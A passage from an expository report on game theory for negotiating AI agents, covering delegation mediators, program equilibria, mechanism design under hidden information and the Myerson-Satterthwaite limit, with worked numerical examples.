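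- If both players delegate, cooperate for both.
- If only one player delegates, defect for that player.

The players now have three options each.

| | Player 2 defects | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 defects** | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **Player 1 delegates** | (1, 1) | (5, 0) | (3, 3) |

If Player 2 delegates, Player 1 gets 3 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The same is true with the players swapped, so both players delegating is a Nash equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than defecting, whatever the other player does.

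In *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz uses nearly the same example and stresses that the mediator can't force anybody to take part. The mediator works because a player who delegates gives up the chance to defect, but only on terms that protect it from a defector. However, mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since a player facing a defector gets 1 whether it defects or delegates. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that mediation adds good equilibria to such games without removing this bad one.

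### Mediated equilibrium

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the general theory in the 2000s. A mediator's program specifies, for every group of players who might delegate, which moves the mediator will make for them, possibly by lottery. The program is a mediated equilibrium if no player gains by opting out while everyone else delegates.

A delegation mediator can do everything that an advising mediator can, and sometimes more. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, the best self-enforcing lottery gave each player 5.25. A delegation mediator can give them 6 each. If both players delegate, it yields for both. If only one delegates, it dares for that player, so the player who opted out gets at most 2.

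Players could also send the mediator messages, but Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that this is unnecessary. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev write in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a "minimal" mediator, which learns only who has agreed to delegate, can achieve any mediated equilibrium. The argument resembles the revelation principle. Because the players have no private information in this theory, the mediator can work out which messages they would have sent in equilibrium and act as if it had received them.

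In symmetric games, where all players have the same options and payoffs don't depend on who is who, some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff. *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, gives an example, restated here with drivers. Ten drivers choose between two roads. The fast road has no delay unless all ten use it, in which case each loses an hour. The slow road always delays a driver by 1.1 hours. Each driver does better on the fast road whatever the others do, so none would follow advice to take the slow one. All ten take the fast road and lose ten hours between them.

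A mediator that steers the cars can choose one driver at random for the slow road. The total delay falls to 1.1 hours, an average of less than seven minutes per driver. If a driver opts out, the mediator sends all the other cars down the fast road, so that driver loses at least an hour. The driver drawn for the slow road would like to back out, but has already handed over control.

With two players, this always works. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that in a symmetric game the mediator can play for a lone delegator so that the other player gets, on average, no more than the delegator, and therefore at most half of the total. If both delegate and the mediator randomizes fairly among the best outcomes, each player gets half of the highest possible total on average, so neither gains by opting out.

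In a strong mediated equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and no group can change strategies together in a way that makes all its members better off. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation passes because no outcome gives both players more than 3.

This standard is demanding in larger games, but Tennenholtz reports that it can be met, with the highest total payoff, in every symmetric game that is also "balanced". Roughly, this means that the players can divide the total so that no group can secure more by itself. Without that condition, the guarantee is weaker. If a symmetric game has n players and n is a multiple of k! (k × (k − 1) × ... × 1), some program achieves the highest total and is safe against groups of up to k players. An even n is enough for safety against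 pairs, and a multiple of 120 is enough for groups of up to five. For other values of n, such a program may or may not exist.

Asymmetric games are harder for a mediator. Davis and colleagues study jobs that share two machines, where each job's delay rises in proportion to the total load on its machine. If two jobs differ in size, the best mediated equilibrium can produce 21 percent more delay than the best possible assignment. If delay can rise with load in any pattern, then in some games a mediator does no better than the best Nash equilibrium.

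### The published program is a bargaining rule

The mediator's threats can usually sustain many outcomes, and its program has to pick one. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of an asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Player 2 can also "sacrifice", which gives 5 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2.

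By defecting for a lone delegator, the mediator can hold the other player to 1. Both players are therefore willing to delegate to any program that gives each of them at least 1 on average. Suppose that, when both delegate, the mediator has Player 2 sacrifice with probability q and otherwise cooperates for both. The average payoffs are then 2 + 3q for Player 1 and 2 − 2q for Player 2, and every q up to one half is acceptable. With (1,1) as the disagreement point, the four bargaining rules from the first section recommend these programs:

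| Rule | Probability of sacrifice | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50% | (3.5, 1) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 10.5% | (2.32, 1.79) |
| Nash | 8.3% | (2.25, 1.83) |
| Egalitarian | 0% | (2, 2) |

Choosing q therefore settles how the players share their gains. A standards committee could publish a mediator that computes, for any game, what each player would get by opting out, and then applies the Nash rule. The agents would decide at run time whether to delegate, but the committee would already have chosen the deal. It would also have chosen the disagreement point, because what a player gets by refusing depends on the threats in the program.

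Some rules may be impossible for a mediator to implement. Peleg and Procaccia study rules that choose an outcome from everybody's preferences, and characterize which of them a mediator can implement when groups of players can leave together. They require the equilibria to lead to exactly the outcomes that the rule selects, so a bad equilibrium like mutual defection would count as a failure even if a good one also existed.

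### Programs that do the mediator's work

The players can sometimes do without a mediator by making their own commitments conditional. This idea is older than the theory of mediators. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces it to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining and Nigel Howard's 1971 work on "metagames". Countries could similarly pass climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones.

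Tennenholtz formalized the idea for software in 2004. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. One such program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Both players submitting CliqueBot is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the program game, or a "program equilibrium".

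CliqueBot is fragile because two companies' versions will defect against each other even if they differ only in variable names. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a sturdier program, DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

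Two DupocBots cooperate if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The two programs' code guarantees that a short enough proof of their cooperation would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists and they find it. No other program can exploit DupocBot, because it never cooperates with a defector.

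A program could also simulate its opponent, though two programs that simulate each other may never finish. One solution is for a program to cooperate without simulating, with some small probability, which eventually ends the chain. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) finds that such programs can't reach every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can.

Tennenholtz proved that CliqueBot-style programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. The players therefore have to choose among many outcomes, as a mediator's designer does, but they choose separately and may choose differently.

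DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can go wrong. Two people send AI assistants to arrange a meeting. The first slot is worth (3,1), the second (1,3) and the third (1,1), and there is no meeting if the assistants choose different slots. Each person may expect the other's program to give in, and so submit a program that always chooses its owner's favorite slot. The assistants then choose different slots and both people get nothing, even though the programs can read each other perfectly.

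Their remedy is a program that can renegotiate. It first works out what the two programs would do by default. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they play the improvement instead. Here, both could replace a failed meeting with the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that being willing to renegotiate need not weaken a hard bargainer's position. As long as nobody punishes this willingness, a player loses nothing by accepting improvements up to the point where each player gets the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In the meeting example, this payoff is 1 for each person. In the B-or-S game from the section on run-time choice, it is 2 for the first player and 1 for the second, and (2,1) is also the limit on what incompatible equilibrium strategies can earn there. But in the report's running example, where the agents have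 the most to disagree about, the Pareto-optimal deals run from (0,6) to (12,0), so the guarantee is zero for both agents.

Program games also assume that each player can read the program the other will actually run. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving programs only partial information about their opponents. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. Players who can't inspect each other's code, or don't want to reveal their own, have a stronger reason to use a mediator.

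### The cost of punishing those who opt out

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone delegator loses nothing when the mediator carries out its threat to defect, since the delegator would have defected anyway. But in Chicken, if Player 2 refuses to delegate and dares, a mediator that dares for Player 1 leaves Player 1 with 0, when yielding would have given it 2. Suppose Player 2 delegates with probability p and otherwise dares. Player 1 then gets 6p on average by delegating, and can always get 2 by yielding on its own, so delegating is worthwhile only if p is above one third.

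The threat is also credible only if nobody can withdraw it. Once Player 2 has refused and is certain to dare, Player 1 would want the mediator to yield. If the mediator's owner can still change the program at that point, Player 2 has little reason to fear the threat. Even a fixed program won't deter a company that has already committed to a stubborn agent.

With many players, even a few mistakes can set off a lot of punishment. If each of 100 players delegates 99 percent of the time, all 100 delegate only 37 percent of the time. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) imagine a restaurant-booking app that punishes one diner for refusing its help by sending everyone else to the same restaurant.

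The proposed mediator never punishes. Each player submits a move and chooses whether to delegate, which lets the mediator change that move. The mediator chooses the moves with the highest total payoff for the delegators, provided that each delegator does at least as well as under the submitted moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who submit "defect" and delegate get 3 each instead of 1.

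In two-player games, letting this Pareto mediator change a move never hurts the player who submitted it. McAleer and colleagues also prove that in any pure-strategy equilibrium where both players delegate, their total payoff is at least as high as in any pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game.

They compared the Pareto mediator with a punishing one in simulations with learning agents. In random games with two players and two moves, the punishing mediator could match the Pareto mediator. With more players or moves it fell behind, and in games with many moves few agents delegated to it. In a game where two agents eat apples and must clean a river to keep the apples growing, the agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time and never to the punishing one.

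The restaurant simulation used 300 restaurants with room for one to ten diners each, and estimated diners' tastes from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were correct, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a planner who assigned every diner to a restaurant. When tastes unknown to the app mattered more than the estimates, it did much better than the planner, because diners could refuse bad assignments.

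These agents learned by trial and error, which makes it hard for a punishing mediator to work, since they rarely all try delegating at once. Agents that can read the program and reason about it might do better. The Pareto mediator still needs a bargaining rule. If the two agents in the running example submit incompatible demands and delegate, maximizing the total gives them (12,0), which leaves Agent 2 no better or worse off than before. McAleer and colleagues note that a designer could maximize a different measure. Maximizing the product of the gains would give (6,4).

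### Learning when to cooperate

With three or more players, a mediator that never punishes encourages free riding. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with three players who can each contribute one unit to a common pot, which doubles and which all three share equally. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two delegate and the mediator contributes for both, they gain 1/3 each, while the player who stayed out gains 4/3. That is more than the 1 that player would gain by joining, so they have no reason to join.

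The mediator can fix this by contributing only 75 percent of the time when just two players delegate. The third player then gains 1 on average by staying out, the same as by joining. A higher probability would reward free riding, and a lower one would hurt the two delegators more than necessary.

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents to test whether it could learn such a program by reinforcement learning, that is, through trial and error. A "naive" mediator maximized only the total payoff of those who delegated. A "constrained" one also had to ensure that delegators did at least as well as they would on their own, and that outsiders did no better than they would by joining. The scores below run from 0, when nobody contributes, to 1, when everybody does.

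| Players | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

With three players, the constrained mediator learned to contribute 77 percent of the time when two delegated, close to the ideal 75 percent. In the game with the sacrifice option, the naive mediator always aimed for the highest total, so Player 2 refused to delegate. The constrained mediator used the sacrifice about 40 percent of the time, and both players nearly always delegated. It learned a deal close to the utilitarian one because its designers had set it to maximize the total.

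How long the agents commit for also matters. In a two-round game, cooperation gave one agent −1 and the other 4 in the first round, and gave both 2 in the second. When the agents decided separately each round, the agent facing the loss delegated only 1 percent of the time in the first round. When they had to decide once for the whole game, it delegated 99 percent of the time, because it expected to come out ahead overall. Choosing a rule at design time has the same advantage on a larger scale, since agents will accept some bad deals as part of a package that benefits them.

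These were small games with known solutions, and later researchers changed both the objective and the setting. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the mediator a separate objective for each agent, to produce fair leaders. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, put 18 language-model agents in a market where they had to barter and could take goods without delivering their own. The agents proposed programs for a mediator, voted on them, and then decided trade by trade whether to delegate to it.

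Over 200 rounds, Ng and Shen added cheaters until they made up nearly half the market. Honest agents earned 1,556 units each with the mediator and 1,209 with communication alone, and the mediator did best of the eight arrangements in the study. Agents used the mediator for 58 percent of trades. Ng and Shen then wrote instructions for language-model saboteurs, and the most effective version reduced honest agents' earnings by 13 percent. But they ran each condition only once, and another version raised earnings by 14 percent, so differences of this size may be partly chance. The 29 percent advantage over communication alone is more convincing, though the agents all used DeepSeek-V3, which is far behind current models.

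### Trusting a mediator, and choosing between several

All of this works only if the mediator runs the program it published. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Player 1 would gain 2 units if the mediator secretly defected on its behalf while cooperating for Player 2, so Player 1 would still profit after paying a bribe of almost 2 units. Player 2 would lose all 3 of its units and might find out only afterwards. A dishonest adviser is less dangerous, because players who suspect it can ignore its advice.

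*Mechanism Design with Strategic Mediators* studies mediators that pursue their own interests, and finds that keeping both them and the agents honest can raise the total cost. In one class of problems, the best randomized procedure can guarantee only that this cost is at most about twice the minimum.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Routing Mediators*, show that what a mediator can achieve also depends on what it knows. They identify a natural class of mediators that can make fair and efficient outcomes safe against groups of players who deviate together. The Pareto mediator has to know the moves of players who didn't delegate, and a player who worries about privacy may not want any mediator to know this much.

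Competition between mediators would let players leave a dishonest one, but it also creates a coordination problem. If the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma delegate to two different mediators, each mediator acts for only one player and therefore defects, so both players get 1.

The players may also disagree about which mediator to use. In the game with the sacrifice option, suppose one mediator uses the sacrifice 40 percent of the time and another never uses it.

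| | Player 2 chooses the first mediator | Player 2 chooses the second mediator |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses the first mediator** | (3.2, 1.2) | (1, 1) |
| **Player 1 chooses the second mediator** | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |

Each player prefers a different mediator, but both would rather share either one than use different ones. Agents face the same conflict when they choose bargaining rules at run time. A vote among the players can settle it, as in Ng and Shen's market, but two players with one vote each may tie. The mediators could instead recognize each other's clients, but they would then have to agree on a value of q.

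## Building in a rule when agents hide what they want

A designer can write "choose the deal with the largest product of gains" into a protocol, but the protocol can only use the payoffs the agents report. Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate the problem with two robots that move blocks. One wants a black block on top of a gray one in a certain place, and the other wants a white block on a gray one somewhere else. Each robot would need 8 operations to reach its goal alone. Together they can achieve both goals in 8 operations, with one robot doing 2 and the other 6. Honest robots toss a coin for the 2-operation job, so each does 4 operations on average, a gain of 4 over working alone.

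Now suppose the first robot falsely claims that its black block can stand on any block, not just a gray one. It could achieve this false goal alone in 2 operations, so it appears to have no reason to do more than 2. The protocol therefore gives it the easy job for certain, and it gains 6 while the honest robot gains 2. The liar also achieves its real goal, because the only arrangement that satisfies both the false goal and the other robot's goal has the black block on a gray one.

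This lie only moves gains from one robot to the other, but if both sides lie, the gains can be lost to both. In the running example, suppose each agent reports what it would get without a deal, and the protocol applies the Nash rule to the reports. Each would actually get 0. Agent 1 considers inventing an outside offer worth 8, and Agent 2 one worth 3.

| | Agent 2 is honest | Agent 2 claims an offer worth 3 |
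|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is honest** | (6, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) |
| **Agent 1 claims an offer worth 8** | (10, 1.33) | (0, 0) |

The agents are now playing a version of Chicken. Each wants to lie if the other is honest, but if both lie, no deal satisfies both claims and they get nothing.

### Deals that take the profit out of lying

A designer can sometimes remove the temptation to hide information by restricting the deals agents can make. In the example from the section on fixing the rule in advance, two postmen each have letters for a near mailbox (a round trip of 1) and a far one (a round trip of 2). Honest postmen save 1.5 each on average. Suppose the protocol only allows deals that divide the letters between them, and one postman hides his letter for the near mailbox. He now seems to need only the far trip, so he would appear to save nothing if the protocol sent him there. The product of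 the two postmen's apparent savings is largest when he goes to the near mailbox, where he can also drop off the hidden letter, so he saves 2 for certain.

The lie fails if the protocol only allows lotteries in which one postman delivers everything. The liar seems to have less work to hand over, so the lottery favors him, and he makes the whole round one time in three instead of one in two. But the rest of the time, he still has to deliver the hidden letter himself. His average saving is 1.33, less than he would save by being honest.

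Zlotkin and Rosenschein study two other lies. A phantom task is one that doesn't exist and that the liar couldn't produce if somebody asked to see it. A decoy doesn't exist either, but the liar can make it on demand, for example by writing a letter to a friend. Which lies pay depends on the deals allowed and on how the costs of tasks combine:

- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately.
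- In a concave domain, an extra task also never costs more for an agent that already has more to do.
- In a modular domain, only tasks that the agents have in common save any work. Sending faxes is an example, since each destination requires one call at a fixed price.

The table lists the lies that can pay if agents face a heavy penalty when others discover a phantom.

| Deals allowed | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
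|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed division of tasks | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding, phantom, decoy | Hiding |
| A lottery over who does which part | Hiding, decoy | Hiding | Hiding |
| A lottery in which one agent does everything | Decoy | None | None |

A committee for fax machines can therefore choose the last kind of deal and stop worrying about these lies, but a committee for postmen on an ordinary road network can't. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, a postman raises his average saving from 1.5 to 1.72 by inventing a letter for an address that adds nothing to his own route but 2 units to the combined one. A postman who knows only that his own route is longer than his rival's can always construct a decoy that may help him and can't hurt him.

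These lotteries don't solve the robots' problem, because the other robot may achieve a hidden goal by accident, whereas a postman who hides a letter has to deliver it himself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not find a protocol that makes honesty worthwhile when goals are private and one agent may achieve another's by accident.

### A strict protocol and a tolerant one

Sometimes agents' goals are obvious, but how much they care about them is not. Two agents at opposite ends of a narrow bridge can see that both want to cross, but neither knows how long the other would wait. Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare two protocols in which each agent first declares the most work it would do to reach its goal, and an agent that declares less usually does less work.

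Suppose two agents each have a goal that takes 8 units of work to achieve alone, and together they can achieve both goals with 8 units in total. If each agent would really do up to 10 units, each does best to declare a limit of 8. This is untrue but harmless, because they still split the work evenly. An agent that declared less than 8 would seem unwilling to achieve its goal alone, and the protocols would then let the other agent either make a take-it-or-leave-it offer or ignore that agent.

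The protocols differ when both agents declare less than 8. The strict one ends the talks, while the tolerant one lets the agents keep negotiating. If each agent is really willing to do at most 6 units, the strict protocol prevents a deal in which each does 4 units and gains 2. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that agents never exaggerate how much they would do.) The tolerant protocol lets honest agents reach that deal. But an agent that expects the other to declare 6 can declare 2, do only 2 units and gain 4. If both try this, they offer only 4 of the 8 units the job takes, and the talks fail.

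Choosing the tolerant protocol over the strict one therefore allows more deals but sacrifices stability. The choice matters in only one of the nine kinds of encounter that Zlotkin and Rosenschein analyze. They add that agents may not exploit the tolerant protocol in practice, because an agent can't be sure which kind of encounter it is in. That is a good reason to prefer the tolerant protocol between strangers, but a weaker one if one company has collected a lot of data about its rivals.

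### Using what the agents know about each other

Economists have a different way to build in a rule without knowing the payoffs. In implementation theory, the designer chooses which moves are available so that self-interested players reach the desired deal, whatever their payoffs are. This is possible because, in most of these models, the players know each other's payoffs even though the designer doesn't.

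In the 1970s, Ehud Kalai and Robert Rosenthal studied an arbitrator in this position in *Arbitration of Two-Party Disputes Under Ignorance*. The simplest procedure is to ask each party separately to describe both parties' payoffs. The arbitrator applies a bargaining rule if the descriptions match, and otherwise there is no deal. In the running example, an agent that expects the other to tell the truth gets nothing if it lies, so it is a Nash equilibrium for both to be honest, and the Nash rule then leads to (6,4).

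Agreeing on a false description of the payoffs is also an equilibrium. If Agent 2 expects Agent 1 to describe payoffs that lead to (9,2), it does best to give the same description and take its 2 units. Maskin and Sjöström, in *Implementation Theory*, accept a procedure only if it has no bad equilibria like this one. A committee that publishes "tell the truth" as its recommended strategy could use the simple procedure, because the committee needs only one good equilibrium. But a powerful company could then insist on its own description, and even an honest disagreement about the payoffs would end the talks.

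### Moulin's auction

Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, found a procedure without these bad equilibria. Haake (2005), in *Two support results for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in small object division markets*, describes it as an auction of "fractions of dictatorship". Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn present it in a form with four steps:

1. Both agents bid a probability of breakdown at the same time.
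2. The lower bidder becomes the leader. If the bids are equal, Agent 1 leads.
3. The leader proposes a deal.
4. The other agent accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the talks break down with the probability that the leader bid. If they don't break down, the agent that rejected the proposal gets its favorite deal.

A high bid makes rejection risky, so a leader who has bid high can offer less. But a low bid is more likely to win the lead. Suppose both agents in the running example bid 60 percent and Agent 1 leads. If Agent 2 rejects the offer, it has a 40 percent chance of getting 6, which is worth 2.4 on average. Agent 1 therefore proposes (8.4, 2.4). Agent 2 would do better by bidding 59 percent. It would then lead, offer Agent 1 41 percent of 12, or 4.92, and keep 4.36.

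The agents have a reason to undercut each other until the bids reach three sevenths, or about 43 percent. If Agent 2 bids three sevenths, Agent 1 can't gain by bidding anything else.

| Agent 1's bid | Leader | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Agent 1 | (5.4, 4.2) |
| 43% (three sevenths) | Agent 1 | (6.86, 3.43) |
| 50% | Agent 2 | (6.86, 3.43) |

Bidding three sevenths also guarantees Agent 1 at least 6.86 on average, whatever Agent 2 bids. If Agent 1 leads, it has to offer Agent 2 four sevenths of 6, or 3.43, and can keep 6.86. If Agent 2 leads, its bid is at most three sevenths, so Agent 1 can reject the offer and get at least four sevenths of 12 on average, or 6.86. In the same way, Agent 2 can guarantee itself 3.43. No deal gives either agent more without giving the other less, so this must be the outcome. Each agent gets four sevenths of its best payoff, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky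 deal.

Whoever runs the auction only has to compare two bids, draw a random number and make sure the agents respect the result, so they never have to learn the payoffs.

### Other rules

*A social choice rule and its implementation in perfect equilibrium* (Howard, 1992) did the same for the Nash rule. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) then gave a single design that works for a whole family of rules. Agent 1 names a pair of fractions, one for each agent. Agent 2 can keep the pair or, if the designer wants the Nash rule, replace it with another pair that has the same product. For the rest of the talks, an agent can give up on a deal and instead get its favorite outcome with a probability equal to its fraction.

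In the running example, if Agent 1 names one half for each, the product is one quarter. Agent 2 then switches to the feasible pair with this product that suits it best, 0.32 and 0.79, and the payoffs are about (3.80, 4.73). Agent 1 does better by naming a pair with a higher product, which leaves Agent 2 less room to choose. The highest feasible product is one third, which only one half and two thirds achieve, and the payoffs are then (6, 4). If Agent 1 names a pair with an even higher product, Agent 2 keeps that pair and gambles on its own favorite deal, and Agent 1 gets nothing.

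To implement a different rule, the designer only has to change what Agent 2 must hold constant. Holding the sum of the fractions constant leads to relative utilitarianism, and holding the smaller fraction constant leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

Moulin and Miyagawa both assume that an agent's favorite deal leaves the other with no more than it would get from disagreement. This is true in the running example, but not in every negotiation. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) reports that Howard's procedure works without this assumption, and that nobody had yet found a procedure that does so for the other rules.

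All these procedures have several stages, and Vartiainen (2006), in *Nash implementation and the bargaining problem*, shows why a single round of simultaneous moves isn't enough. Suppose two players share a cake. If neither minds risk, the Nash rule gives each a half. If Player 2 is afraid of risk, the rule gives that player less, only a third in one example. But fear of risk only makes gambles less attractive, so any alternative that Player 2 didn't prefer to the even split before is still no better. If the players' moves led to the even split in equilibrium before, neither player has a reason to change them now, even though the rule calls for a different division. Haake and Trockel (2007) credit Howard with this objection to implementing the Nash rule. Vartiainen extends it to every rule that always picks a single Pareto-optimal deal and treats the players symmetrically. Adding stages lets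 the designer rule out equilibria that depend on threats no player would carry out.

A game in which each player has a dominant strategy would be better still, since nobody would need to predict what the others will do. Haake (1998), in *Implementation of the Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solution in Dominant Strategies*, constructs such a game for any number of players. But no fixed protocol for cutting a cake could give players dominant strategies that lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky division for all preferences, because the fearful Player 2, who gets about 38 percent of the cake under that rule, could get half by making the moves that are best for somebody who doesn't mind risk.

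A result like Haake's therefore needs a narrower range of preferences, or a game whose rules depend on the players' true payoffs. Haake's 2005 paper contains games of the second kind, in which two agents use budgets to buy objects and one agent's prices are the other's true valuations. Strategic play in these games can lead to the Kalai-Smorodinsky deal, but a standards committee couldn't publish the rules of such a game without already knowing what the agents want.

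### When the agents don't know each other's payoffs

Goel and Krishnaswamy say the main limitation of this literature is that it assumes the players have complete information about each other, even though the designer may not. The players need that information to use these procedures well. Suppose Agent 1 wins Moulin's auction with a bid of three sevenths, slightly misjudges Agent 2's payoffs and proposes (7.5, 3). Agent 2 rejects because it can get 3.43 on average by doing so. Agent 1 then gets 0 whether or not the talks break down. By trying to gain another 0.64, it has lost the 6.86 it could have had.

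Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without this knowledge, some loss is often unavoidable. In their model, a seller owns an object and a buyer may want it. Each knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Both care only about their average gain in money. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that no protocol can then have an equilibrium that meets three conditions:

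- The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part, even after learning its own valuation.
- Nobody outside puts in money.

The proof relies on the fact that buyers with high values and sellers with low costs must earn enough to stop them from pretending otherwise. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade takes place, a buyer with a value of 0.50 trades half the time. A buyer with a value of 0.51 could act the same way and gain an extra 0.01 in each trade, so it must expect at least 0.005 more. Adding up these increases from a value of zero shows that a buyer with value v must expect at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same argument, sellers must also get at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together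 must therefore get at least 1/3 on average, but the trades produce an average gain of only 1/6.

### The best that any protocol can do

The only way to meet all three conditions is to give up some trades. If the object changes hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by some minimum, both sides trade less often and have less to gain by misstating their value or cost. That minimum has to be at least 1/4 for the rule to meet the conditions.

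| | Every worthwhile trade | Only trades with a gap of at least 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gains from trade | 1/6 (0.167) | 9/64 (0.141) |
| Least the buyer must get | 1/6 | 9/128 |
| Least the seller must get | 1/6 | 9/128 |
| Shortfall | 1/6 | 0 |

This is the best possible result. It loses 44 percent of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable, so the two sides still get 84 percent of the possible gains.

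A simple protocol can achieve it. If both valuations were public, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all set the price halfway between them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a protocol that sets the price halfway between the valuations the two sides report. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value v reports 2v/3 + 1/12, and a seller with cost c reports 2c/3 + 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.9 and a seller with a cost of 0.3 report about 0.68 and 0.45 and trade at about 0.57. But a buyer with a value of 0.8 and a seller with a cost of 0.6 report about 0.62 and 0.65, so they miss a trade worth 0.2 because the buyer's report is below the seller's.

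So building the Nash rule into a protocol can work as well as any protocol could, even though almost everybody misreports. But it also has many worse equilibria, and the agents need to know how likely each valuation is. A cautious committee might prefer to fix the price at 1/2 and let each side say yes or no. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and the average gain is 1/8, or 75 percent of what is possible. Giving up another 9 percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a protocol that agents can't manipulate.

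### Why nobody can bargain around the limit

Agents can't avoid the problem at run time by talking longer or inventing a better procedure. By the revelation principle, a mediator that asks for honest reports could match the result of any procedure they choose, and the theorem covers every such mediator. The theorem applies equally to a protocol from a standards committee, including the monotonic concession protocol, and to a delegation mediator, since an agent can lie to the program that plays for it or decline to use it. Some trades are lost under all three views, which differ only in who decides which ones.

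A designer can avoid the limit by changing the conditions. The most direct way is to pay the shortfall, which would cost an average of 1/6 per meeting in the example. The theorem also doesn't apply when everybody knows that the buyer values the object more than the seller does, since a fixed price between the two ranges always works. In a large market, one trader's report hardly affects the price, so traders have less to gain by misreporting.

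Another escape is to have both sides commit themselves before they learn their valuations. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed payments for this situation in the 1970s. In the example, the two sides report v and c, trade whenever v is higher, and the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not they trade. A buyer who reports a higher value trades more often but also pays more, and the two effects balance exactly at the truth. Every worthwhile trade takes place, and each side gains 1/12 on average, compared with 9/128 under the best voluntary protocol.

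This gives design time an advantage over run time, because companies can sign such a contract before their agents know anything about a particular deal. But the contract has to be binding, because a buyer who learns that its own value is below about 0.41 expects to lose money and would rather back out.

A designer may also be able to change who owns what at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* describes a bidding game for partners who want to end a joint business. The game gives the business to the partner who values it most, and neither partner expects to lose by taking part. Many partnership contracts instead let one side name a price at which the other must either buy or sell. That can give the business to the partner who values it less, because the side naming the price usually won't reveal its true valuation.

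Equal partners are easier to satisfy because neither knows whether they will end up buying or selling, or therefore which way to exaggerate. If each partner owns half the business and their valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving it to the partner who values it more produces an average gain of 1/6, and the two need only 1/12 between them to be honest. If one partner owns the whole business, the average gain is still 1/6, but the two need 1/3. In such a case, a designer can do more by changing the disagreement point than by choosing a better bargaining rule.

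## Whether people and AI agents follow recommendations

The price protocol in the previous section captures 84 percent of the possible gains only if the buyer and the seller both play one particular equilibrium out of many. A designer can recommend that equilibrium, but each side has to believe that the other will follow the recommendation, and the theory doesn't guarantee that.

The second point on which the three views differ is whether people and AI agents will follow recommendations. Zlotkin and Rosenschein rely on companies to adopt a published strategy, and a mediator that only gives advice needs the players to follow it every time they meet. People who would leave the choice to the agents can object that agents will do what seems best to them at run time, whatever anyone has recommended. Experiments with students and language models give some evidence on who is right.

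### A mediator that hides who is strong

Myerson showed that a mediator can make conflict less likely even without money, the power to enforce a deal or information of its own. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani built a model of this in 2015, and *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model on students.

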